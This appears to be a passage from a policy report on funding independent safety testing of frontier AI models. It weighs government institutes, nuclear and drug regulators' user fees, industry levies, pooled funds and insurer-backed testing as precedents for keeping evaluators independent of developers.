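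It is unclear who was supposed to pay Scale. The institute could hardly have paid for much testing out of $10 million a year. Developers would have gone to Scale directly, so they were probably supposed to pay, though Scale might have offered the tests cheaply to attract other business.

If developers had paid for the tests, the scheme would have been auditee-pays with a government endorsement. The government would have helped to design the tests and approved the tester, which is better than leaving both to the developer. But a developer could have skipped the tests or kept a bad result to itself. Scale would also have been testing companies that might buy its data. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, which would have made Scale a poor choice to test models from Meta or Meta's competitors.

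It is also unclear whether any developer used the scheme. Saving public money this way remains attractive, but a government that authorises a private tester should at least publish who pays the tester and require it to report every result to the government.

### Ways to protect public testing

A multi-year budget would help CAISI more than a slightly larger one-year budget, because it could hire people without worrying about each stopgap funding bill. Congress could appropriate money that remains available for several years, but the White House could still tell CAISI what to do with it. Similarly, in February 2025, the British government continued to fund its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

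Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, since only Congress could repeal the law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work "but maybe a little bit better". However, a law that only established CAISI wouldn't have prevented the events of 2026, because the president could still have removed its director and stopped its reports. A more useful law would require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date and send any secret details to Congress. Officials could then suppress a finding only by breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.

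The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. A separate draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI license IVOs, the independent bodies that would assess developers. A department without a duty to promote American business might be more willing to hear bad news. Some lawmakers have suggested the Departments of Energy and War, but these might be even more inclined to keep bad news secret.

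Several national institutes could also test the same model. Suppose each has a 30% chance of losing its freedom to publish in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that two institutes both lose it in the same year is 9%, and the chance that three do is less than 3%. In 2026, AISI's findings continued to appear in system cards after CAISI had stopped publishing.

The leading American developers can refuse access to every institute at once, so the institutes' risks overlap. The US government could presumably also use export controls to keep an American model from a foreign institute. AISI and CAISI already have a memorandum of understanding to share research and test models together. It would offer more protection if, when one government stopped its institute from publishing joint results, the other institute could still publish them.

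## Do fees paid by industry capture a regulator?

Fees from industry don't seem to capture a regulator by themselves, but the conditions attached to them can change how carefully it works. A government that doesn't want its model testing to depend on yearly appropriations could charge developers instead. In the United States, the nuclear and drug regulators already charge fees to reactor owners and drug makers. Critics have accused both regulators of being too close to the companies that pay them, while others consider the nuclear regulator too slow and expensive.

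### How the nuclear regulator gets its money

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors, fuel plants and other users of nuclear material. It operates under fee recovery, which means it must recoup its budget, in whole or part, from the firms it regulates. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Fees Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2005) traces how Congress raised the share of the budget recovered through fees from 33% in the late 1980s to about 100% from fiscal 1991. Congress later lowered it in steps to 90%. The 2019 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act set the target at about 100% again but excluded certain activities.

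The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't spend the fees it collects. According to its answers to common questions, Congress decides its budget and provides all the money, and the NRC then bills companies and passes the fees to the Treasury by the end of the year. Charging a company more therefore doesn't increase the NRC's budget.

The current figures come from the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

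| Fiscal 2026 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Budget set by Congress | $971.5 million |
| Activities excluded from fee recovery | $152.6 million |
| Total to recover through fees | $818.8 million |
| Part recovered through charges for specific services | $188.2 million |
| Part recovered through annual charges | $630.6 million |

Fees therefore cover about 84% of the budget, and taxpayers cover the rest.

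#### Annual charges

Annual charges pay for work that the NRC doesn't do for any one company, such as writing rules. The owner of each of the 95 operating power reactors owes $5,554,000 per reactor for 2026, plus $325,000 for oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning. The amount doesn't depend on how the NRC judges the plant.

When reactors close, this method raises the charge for the owners of those that remain. If ten closed and the NRC still needed $527.6 million from the group, the charge per reactor would rise to $6.2 million. The 2019 law limits such increases. According to the text in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), the annual charge on an operating reactor should stay at or below its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable. The NRC can waive the cap for a year if it reports to Congress.

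#### Hourly charges

The NRC charges by the hour for inspections and most large reviews, at a full rate of $337. To calculate this rate, it adds up the pay of staff who work directly on its programmes, the cost of supporting those programmes, and general overheads such as rent and computers. It then divides the total, $788.9 million, by the 2.34 million hours it expects those staff to work. Their pay accounts for less than half of the rate.

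Developers of advanced reactors pay a lower rate, now $154, under the ADVANCE Act of 2024. This rate covers only the pay of staff who work directly on reactor safety. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) set up the two rates, and the lower one took effect in October 2025. Other companies don't have to make up the difference, because Congress excluded the overheads that the lower rate leaves out from fee recovery. Taxpayers will cover $19.4 million of these overheads in 2026.

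Suppose a review takes 100,000 staff hours, roughly what 68 people can do in a year.

| | Full rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Charge per hour | $337 | $154 |
| Bill for 100,000 hours | $33.7 million | $15.4 million |
| Extra charge if the review takes 10% longer | $3.37 million | $1.54 million |

The applicant would usually pay for outside contractors as well. The example is realistic in scale, since total fees for two certified reactor designs were $45 million to $70 million each, according to the NRC's answers.

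### Does the NRC yield to the companies that pay?

The NRC gets most of its budget back from reactor owners and might be reluctant to upset them, but an owner has none of the power that a developer has over Alder, the imaginary evaluator hoping for another contract. The owner can't refuse to pay, hire a different regulator or reduce the NRC's budget by withdrawing its business. The NRC could order a plant to stop running for a month without losing any money itself, even though the plant would lose a great deal.

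The NRC has sometimes yielded anyway. In late 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could check for cracks. The NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel to its thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

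This was a serious failure and looks like capture. But fees are a poor explanation for it, because the NRC's budget would have been the same if it had insisted on the December date. A regulator funded entirely by taxes could also sympathise with a company it deals with every week, or hesitate to impose a large cost without firm proof of danger.

#### Pressure from Congress

Congress has much more power over the NRC's income than any reactor owner does. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget. He met with the NRC's chair and threatened to cut that budget by about a third unless the agency changed its approach to regulation, as he later described in a book. The NRC then overhauled how it inspected plants. Some of the changes may have been sensible, since inspectors can waste time on trivial faults, but the threat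 shows how industry's complaints can reach a regulator through the legislature.

At that time, fees covered nearly the whole NRC budget. Domenici's threat worked because Congress still decided how much the agency could spend, and he could have made the same threat if taxpayers had funded all of it.

Fees could still make such pressure more likely, because they give companies a reason to want a smaller regulator. If the NRC's budget fell by 10% and its charges fell in proportion, an owner would save about $550,000 a year for each reactor. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works reports that fees had drawn more than 1,000 public comments and thousands of letters and phone calls by early 1994. Many were about fairness. For example, companies objected to paying for international work and for services that the NRC gave free to nonprofit universities. The NRC recommended removing such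 costs from the fees, which would have lowered the share of its budget that fees covered to about 90%, and Congress eventually adopted that level. This shows that companies paying the fees could change who funded the NRC, which is a smaller matter than getting it to ignore a safety problem.

On the other hand, fees make budget cuts less attractive to a legislature that wants to save public money. Cutting $100 million from work that fees pay for would save taxpayers nothing, because the Treasury would also collect $100 million less. The cut would still appeal to a legislator who wants to please reactor owners, since it would lower their fees. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

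Fees also don't protect a regulator from the president. For fiscal 2026, the NRC expected the staff who work directly on its programmes to fall by the equivalent of about 121 full-time posts, mostly because of voluntary departures, including those under the federal government's Deferred Resignation Program. Its total budget rose by $27.4 million that year. The full hourly rate it charges companies rose by about 6%, mainly because the NRC had fewer working hours over which to spread its costs.

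### Does hourly billing make reviews longer?

Supporters of new reactors make almost the opposite complaint. *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, compares the NRC's fees with those of other agencies and argues for reform and more public investment. The group's *Unlocking Nuclear Innovation through NRC Fee Reform* (2023) concludes that the fees slow innovation and limit the NRC's ability to review advanced designs. It also finds "no evidence that the current fee model enables innovation", which is a strange test because Congress introduced the fees to recover costs.

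Contrary to the simplest version of the complaint, the NRC doesn't earn more by working slowly, because the Treasury gets the fees. If the NRC expected the example review to take another 10,000 hours, it would expect an extra $3.37 million in hourly charges and could collect that much less in annual charges, or about $35,000 less for each of 95 reactors. The other reactor owners would gain from the slow review, and the NRC's budget would stay the same.

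A weaker version of this argument is more convincing. Before 2026, an extra month of questions cost the applicant money but took only staff time from the NRC, so the agency had little financial reason to stop. A long queue of work could also help it argue for more staff. Neither point shows that the extra questions were unnecessary. An agency would have reason to be cautious however it was paid, because it gets blamed for approving a dangerous reactor, while few people notice if it asks for one test too many.

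Fees are a burden on newcomers because a start-up may have to pay tens of millions of dollars before it sells any electricity, whereas an established owner can pay out of its income from running plants. The lower hourly rate more than halves the example bill, and since 2019 taxpayers have also paid for preparing rules and methods for advanced reactors. A fixed charge for every AI assessment would create a similar problem for a new developer, though developers of frontier models usually have much more money than reactor start-ups.

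#### The 2026 fee caps

An executive order from President Trump in May 2025 called for fixed deadlines for Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews and caps on review fees. The NRC has put the caps into effect before the deadlines. For applications accepted since 1 October 2026, it sets a maximum fee based on past reviews of the same type and expected savings, then lowers it if the application looks simpler. It can raise the cap only if the applicant causes substantial delay or extra work for reasons a diligent applicant could have controlled.

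The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* quotes the NRC's announcement that applicants will now know the most they could have to pay. That should help a start-up raise money. But if the NRC exceeds a cap for any other reason, it can't charge the applicant or other licensees for the extra hours. The NRC says it would continue the review and could use the exclusions from fee recovery to deal with the cost.

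Some commenters on the plan feared that staff would become reluctant to do work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would drag out their dealings with the NRC. The NRC disagreed, and expects the caps to make staff identify important safety issues early and applicants cooperate promptly. Both predictions are plausible, and it is too soon to know which is right. A reviewer who finds something odd when fees are near the cap now has to decide whether to pursue it at the agency's expense. The NRC says it will monitor spending closely during reviews, so the reviewer will presumably know how many hours are left before the cap is reached.

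### Drug fees and deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under deadlines for much longer. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a drug company pays a fee when it asks the FDA to approve a new drug. The fee, now more than $4 million for most new drugs, doesn't depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide on most applications by a deadline.

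Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Opponents of the original law had warned that the FDA would become too dependent on drug companies. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA promised to meet the deadlines for 90% of new drugs, and that average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

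The FDA's fee programme expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new performance goals with the industry and sends them to Congress. No law forces the FDA to meet a deadline, but if it regularly missed its goals, it would have a harder time getting the programme renewed and could lose many of its reviewers. Drug companies therefore have some influence over the terms of their own oversight, even though no company can withhold its fee over a particular decision.

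#### Approvals close to the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines had made approvals less reliable. Using approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, they found that once the deadlines existed, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

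The drugs approved close to the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the estimate would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved near the deadline were withdrawn, with an interval from about 3% to 36%.

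An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause trouble later. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were probably difficult cases too. Hurried work at the end of a review is a reasonable explanation, though the study couldn't observe what reviewers did in the final weeks.

In a letter to the journal, FDA officials said the study had misclassified some drugs, and that they found no significant difference in safety when they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion. There were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result a lot, so the dispute is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 5.5. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs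 approved just before the deadline. The evidence as a whole suggests that deadlines did some harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

Even the original estimate wouldn't show that companies' money made the FDA lenient. The study compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and companies paid fees for many drugs in both groups. Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on a tax-funded FDA. It could also have introduced the fees without deadlines, and the FDA might then have used the extra staff to review drugs more thoroughly. Patients would have waited longer for useful drugs, a harm that the count of withdrawals doesn't measure.

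### The conditions that come with the money

The two agencies collect money from the companies they regulate but attract different complaints, largely because the money comes with different conditions.

| | Applicant's cost if the review takes longer | Pressure on the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| NRC before the caps | $337 or $154 for each extra hour | Little financial reason to finish |
| NRC with the caps | No extra fee above the cap, unless the applicant is at fault | Finish before the fee reaches the cap |
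| FDA drug review | No extra fee, but sales start later | Decide by the deadline |

AI evaluators already work under tight time limits without any such law, as SecureBio did with Astra. A public testing body that charged developers could avoid those limits if the law gave it access for as long as it needed. But if developers could negotiate its deadlines every five years, they might regain much of the control they had lost over individual tests.

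A deadline for AI testing could do less harm if the regulator faced no penalty for missing it. For example, the law could let the regulator extend a review by publishing a short explanation, with the developer paying for the extra hours up to a second limit. Developers would reasonably object that a few weeks' delay can cost them far more than the fee. The regulator would need a good reason to extend a review, such as an attack that a model completed only once in ten attempts.

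A new AI regulator would also charge far fewer companies than the NRC does. The NRC bills more than 2,400 licensees, and no single reactor provides even 1% of its fees. If six frontier developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would provide about 17%. A developer that stopped building frontier models, or moved abroad, would leave a noticeable gap in the budget. Unlike the NRC, the regulator might then have to worry about losing a single payer, unless the legislature promised to cover the shortfall.

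## How would an industry levy or pooled fund work?

A levy would charge every frontier developer under a fixed rule, and a pooled fund would use the money to hire evaluators. Developers would pay for testing without choosing who does it. The Gujarat trial paid its auditors from a central pool. Anthropic says it favours pooled or government funding in the long term, but frontier developers don't yet pay into a compulsory fund.

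A levy and a pooled fund can each exist without the other. Developers could set up a fund voluntarily, and a government could spend a levy on its own testing institute.

### The proposals

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing for Tech Policy Press in July 2025, proposed an AI Assessment Fund that the leading developers would create themselves. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, for example by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, and philanthropists could contribute more.

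In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory fund that would hire independent verification organizations (IVOs).

| | AI Assessment Fund | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | No | Yes, by law |
| Charge | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Fee based on expected workload, on a sliding scale |
| Who runs it | Independent nonprofit, with input from industry and civil society | Administrator that neither companies nor IVOs help to govern |
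| Who assigns evaluators | The fund | A committee whose members serve fixed terms |
| How evaluators get paid | By the fund; terms unspecified | By the fund, at agreed milestones |
| If a company won't pay | Unspecified | Legal enforcement |

An appendix to the January 2026 report by Brundage and colleagues lists levies run by an industry body or an independent entity, pools run by a regulator, payment by insurers or business customers, and mixtures of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they found little evidence on how well any of the alternatives works, so they don't choose one and recommend research first. Their caution about choosing a funding model still seems right, though other industries offer useful precedents for parts of one.

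### The basis of the charge

A levy can have a fixed rate or a fixed total. If the rate is fixed, for example at 0.05% of capital spending, the fund's income grows with that spending, whether or not testing costs more. If the total is fixed, someone sets a budget and divides it among the companies, so the remaining companies pay more when one leaves.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed American companies, divides a fixed total among the companies it charges. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each company pays in proportion to its share of their combined market value, with investment funds counted at 10% of their value. Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, puts the total for these companies at $280.3 million, so a company with 1% of the combined value would owe about $2.8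 million.

Market value would be a poor basis for an AI levy. Private developers' shares don't trade daily, and Google's market value depends heavily on businesses other than frontier models.

#### The European Union's court cases

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines a yearly fee under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on illegal content and other online risks. The European Commission divides its estimated costs among the services, adjusting each share for the number of users. The Commission says the fee can't exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year. Under the same cap, a frontier developer that made a loss would pay nothing, even if its models were dangerous.

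Counting users has caused the most trouble. According to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission used data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its counting method to the fee decision. In September 2025, the court annulled the decisions that had set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements the law.

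The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it left the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final. The Commission has appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026).

Companies have since challenged later fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that they object to the use of group-wide profits as well as to the user counts. Eleven cases were pending at the end of March, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), but every company had still paid its latest fee on time, for a total of €54.8 million. An AI levy could probably avoid some lawsuits like these by putting the whole formula in the law and using a figure that companies already have to report.

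#### Spending, revenue or workload

Koivula and Tlaie's charge would have cost each leading company about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Capital spending is an attractive basis because it tends to rise before a new generation of models appears. But a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, while the cloud company it rents from has a lot. The rule would have to cover rented computing and specify how much of a shared data centre counts as AI development.

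Revenue is easier to audit, though a company like Google would have to separate its AI sales from its other revenue. Under a revenue-based levy, a developer that kept its best model for internal use would pay nothing for it until the model earned money.

Kalkar and colleagues would base each developer's fee on the expected work of testing its models, which depends on factors such as the number of model families, material changes to them, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. Unlike a charge on revenue, this would give the developer a reason to describe a change as minor or to argue that evaluators need less access.

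### What a 0.1% levy would raise

In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. A 0.1% levy on those amounts would raise about $135 million a year from the two companies.

That would cover the UK AI Security Institute's £60 million budget (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound), the roughly $15 million available to its American counterpart, CAISI, and METR's estimated payroll of $15 million, and leave $25 million. It could instead pay for nearly 500 assessments like the hypothetical $273,000 one. Brundage and colleagues therefore seem right that even a small levy could support a large expansion in some cases.

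These revenue figures are unaudited run rates, which usually project a recent month's or quarter's sales over a full year. The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion seven weeks before Axios's report. At that figure, OpenAI would owe about $40 million instead of $70 million. A real levy would have to use audited revenue from a completed year, which would be well below the latest run rate for a company growing this fast.

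The fund might also struggle to spend the money. At $300,000 per person, $135 million would pay for 450 people, but Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety.

The European Commission had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2025, when it expected its supervision under the Digital Services Act to cost €58.2 million but spent only €42.6 million. About half of the gap came from hiring staff later than planned. The Commission will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. An AI fund should have a similar rule, so that its managers aren't tempted to hire weak evaluators just to use up its income.

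### Who collects the money

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run their fund, partly because competitors that pool money may raise antitrust concerns. They cite the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute ran independently at first. The founders of a voluntary fund may be able to change its independent management later, so the fund's founding documents should make this difficult.

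Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, has stronger protection. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust's legal entity holds the board members' contracts, and ending one requires the agreement of a separate group of trustees, so Meta can't simply dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. An evaluator funded this way would be safe from a sudden cut but might still worry about the next top-up, much as a contractor worries about renewal.

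The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Its research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A regulator and the industry it regulates would rarely want the same biased result, so this mix of funders seems better than several companies with similar interests. Public co-funding of AI testing would also limit the disruption if a developer stopped paying.

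In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the administrator would sit under the body that designates IVOs but have its own governance. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year. The proposal borrows this arrangement from the PCAOB, whose budget and fee the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve.

In January 2026, the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The fee fell 18.4%, from $374.9 million (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*) to $306.0 million. These cuts may have been sensible, but a government that disliked an AI fund's findings could use the same process to shrink it.

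General spending cuts can apply even to money that companies provide. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) notes that the White House budget office requires the PCAOB to hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million. The PCAOB can now use the $22.8 million it held back in 2025, so the rule mostly delays its spending.

### Who assigns the evaluators

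The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a precedent only for collecting the money. Its fee pays for overseeing auditors, and companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. An AI fund that hired evaluators would change the incentives much more than the PCAOB's fee does.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, IVOs would bid for each assignment by submitting an evaluation plan. The committee would first check each bid's technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, then compare costs only among the bids that passed. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition not decided on price alone. An IVO's record in quality reviews would also count. Committee members would have to disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from the affected decisions.

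This would largely stop developers from selecting lenient evaluators. In the earlier example, where a developer kept whichever evaluator gave it a clean report, rotation would raise the share of assessments with a serious concern from 30% back to 40%.

A developer could still challenge an assignment over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the IVO's qualifications. These are fair grounds, but if only two IVOs can test for biological risks, a developer that successfully challenges one has in effect chosen the other. The committee should therefore publish the challenges and its decisions on them.

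Koivula and Tlaie would let an assessor work with the same company for a set period before another takes over, as British rules do for auditors of listed companies.

A fund also needs a way to order extra assessments after an incident. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for a review by a "skilled person", whom either the regulator or the firm appoints. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of IVOs for similar reviews, with someone independent approving the scope and budget. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, such a panel could start work without waiting for the developer's invitation.

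### How the fund would pay

Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts.

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Ordinary evaluations and monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident response and retesting |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable methods, training and proficiency tests |
| Public reporting | Publication of combined findings |
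| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews |

The protected reserve may be the most valuable of these, because re-checks were an important part of the Gujarat reforms and evaluators rarely have money for them. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this spending. A $135 million fund that put 15% into the reserve would have about $20 million for re-checks, enough to repeat 74 of the $273,000 assessments in full.

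The fund would pay IVOs when they finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted the final assessment. It would accept the work if the evaluators were properly certified and had followed their plan, documenting and justifying any changes. It wouldn't pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so IVOs would have no direct reason to hide or exaggerate problems.

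Payment by milestone could leave a small IVO short of cash. In the earlier budget, four people working for six weeks cost $144,000, and an IVO might have to pay much of that before reaching the first milestone. An advance would help cover these early costs.

The approved plan could also discourage an IVO from following an unexpected lead. But unlike a contractor paid by the developer, an IVO could ask the administrator for reserve funds without telling the developer what it was looking for.

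### When a developer refuses to pay or leaves

A company has 30 days to pay the PCAOB before interest accrues at 6% a year. Refusing to pay breaks the law, and the board may report it to the SEC, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. The more effective penalty is that an auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its fee is overdue, and listed companies need those opinions. This restriction doesn't apply while a company has a petition pending over its bill, and a company that needs its audit report for an official filing or to issue securities can get a short, one-time exception.

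Refusing to test the models of developers that don't pay would backfire wherever AI testing is voluntary, because a developer could avoid testing by not paying. The penalty would work better under a mandate like the one in Illinois, because a developer that hadn't paid couldn't get the audit it needed.

Developers could also leave the scheme. A company that gives up its listing after the PCAOB's yearly calculation date still owes that year's fee. The DSA fee depends partly on how many days a service was on the Commission's list. The Commission removed Stripchat, a pornography platform, from the list during 2025 but still set a fee for it that year, which Stripchat is contesting in court.

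Because the DSA fee depends on users in the EU, a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. A levy on sales within a country would have the same advantage, though a developer could still withdraw its products from that country. Kalkar and colleagues call for advance payment and sufficient reserves, which would at least let evaluators finish assessments already under way.

### Free-riding

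A voluntary fund gives each developer a reason to let the others pay. Suppose there are six developers and every $1 spent on testing brings the industry $2 worth of public trust, shared equally. Each developer then gets back only 33 cents for every dollar it contributes. All six would gain if each paid $10 million, but any one of them would be about $6.7 million better off by contributing nothing while the others paid.

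Brands that sign the International Accord, a safety agreement in the garment industry, pay on a sliding scale. The agreement has the same weakness because no brand has to sign it.

Members can also threaten to leave. If one of the six objected to a harsh report, it could leave and take a sixth of the fund's income with it, and the administrator might start to prefer milder evaluators. A compulsory levy solves both problems but needs a law. Koivula and Tlaie's fund could start sooner, and it would be much more credible if the founding members committed their money for five years with no right to withdraw it.

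### Influence of the largest payers

When the PCAOB's fee was new, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the 1,000 largest payers would provide 87% of the money, or less than 0.1% each on average. In the example above, OpenAI alone would provide 52% of the levy.

A compulsory levy would stop OpenAI from withholding that money, but the company could still sue or lobby for a lower rate. Cutting the rate by a tenth would save it $7 million a year, which could pay for a lot of lobbying. Kalkar and colleagues' ban on companies helping to govern the fund is therefore necessary, but it won't remove all of the companies' influence. Koivula and Tlaie's plan offers less protection against that influence because the fund's seed money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers. If their fund goes ahead, the Forum shouldn't choose who runs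 it.

### The power of a single administrator

An evaluator that depends on one fund for all its work has to please the fund's administrator. Suppose Alder, the imaginary evaluator, gets four $500,000 assignments a year from the fund. If a disagreement with the administrator lowered its chance of getting each assignment by 10 percentage points, Alder would lose $200,000 in expected income. A disagreement with a single developer over a $500,000 contract would have to lower Alder's chance of renewal by 40 points to cause the same loss.

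The administrator would have no product to protect, so it would have less reason than a developer to want a reassuring report. But it might favour familiar methods, avoid evaluators that cause political trouble, or make bad choices. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins as saying that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" and that SEC oversight is a crucial check on the board's considerable authority. An AI fund would have even more power over evaluators if it paid them and decided which ones got work.

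Published rules, appeals and fixed terms would help protect evaluators. Continuing philanthropic grants alongside the fund would also help, because a good evaluator that the committee kept rejecting could still work and publish its objections.

### The burden on small developers

The PCAOB doesn't charge ordinary companies worth $75 million or less. Euromoney reported that just under two-thirds of the companies the PCAOB did bill would pay $1,000 or less. A levy proportional to revenue could also keep charges low for small AI developers. At 0.1%, a developer with $50 million in revenue would owe $50,000, whereas a fee covering the full cost of one assessment would be $273,000, or more than 0.5% of its revenue.

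Kalkar and colleagues' sliding scale could reduce that difference, but they also want businesses that use AI to contribute as the market for IVOs grows. Many of these businesses would be small, and collecting a few hundred dollars from each might not be worth the trouble.

A small developer can still build a dangerous model, so exempting it from the levy shouldn't exempt it from testing. The law could set one threshold for payment, based on revenue, and another for testing, based on what the model can do. The larger developers would then pay for some of the testing of their smaller competitors' models. They might object, but ten such assessments a year would take only about 2% of a $135 million fund.

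## Would insurers pay for honest testing?

Insurers have good reason to pay for honest tests of the risks they cover, but they cover very few of the dangers frontier models pose. An insurer loses money if a lenient test leads it to insure a company that later causes an expensive accident. An insurer that hired Alder, the imaginary evaluator, would therefore have a reason to drop it for missing a problem, whereas a developer might drop it for reporting one.

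Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that this would also improve the incentives of evaluators, who currently have no financial stake to match the risks they assess. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would profit from a larger market for AI insurance.

The argument depends on four conditions:

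- The insured losses are large enough to justify the cost of testing.
- The insurer can measure the risk well enough to set a price.
- The insurer can refuse cover, and a refusal hurts the company.
- Claims arrive soon enough to show the insurer which tests work.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Electrical equipment was a new cause of fires in the 1890s, and property insurers paid for the damage. In 1894 they backed a small testing laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In the early twentieth century, the fees manufacturers paid UL to test their products replaced the insurers' money.

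UL was a nonprofit for most of its history. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. A related nonprofit that writes standards sold the shares in the offering and kept control of the company.

UL therefore came to be paid the same way as company auditors. Its certification mark probably stayed credible because manufacturers needed the mark to satisfy others. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to treat the mark as a basic test of an electrical product, and electrical codes now require certification by UL or another approved body for some products. If these users stopped trusting the mark, manufacturers would have little reason to pay for it.

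UL also tests products against written standards and inspects factories without warning to check that later products match the one it tested. It can withdraw its mark if they don't. If a certified heater starts a fire, investigators may still find UL's mark on it. An AI evaluator that misses a dangerous capability is much less likely to be caught.

Manufacturers can now choose among competing laboratories, which could encourage leniency. But the American workplace safety regulator approves and audits the laboratories whose certification counts under its rules, and they test against recognised standards. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard yet, and UL's process may be too slow to provide one. UL studied a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in 1995 and published a standard for it in late 1996, and the American electrical code required it in 1999. Several generations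 of AI models could be released and replaced in that time.

### Boilers and cars

Boiler insurers inspected the boilers they covered. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,000 people. It could refuse to cover a boiler that its inspectors found unsafe. Boilers were similar enough, and exploded often enough, for the company to learn what its inspectors should look for.

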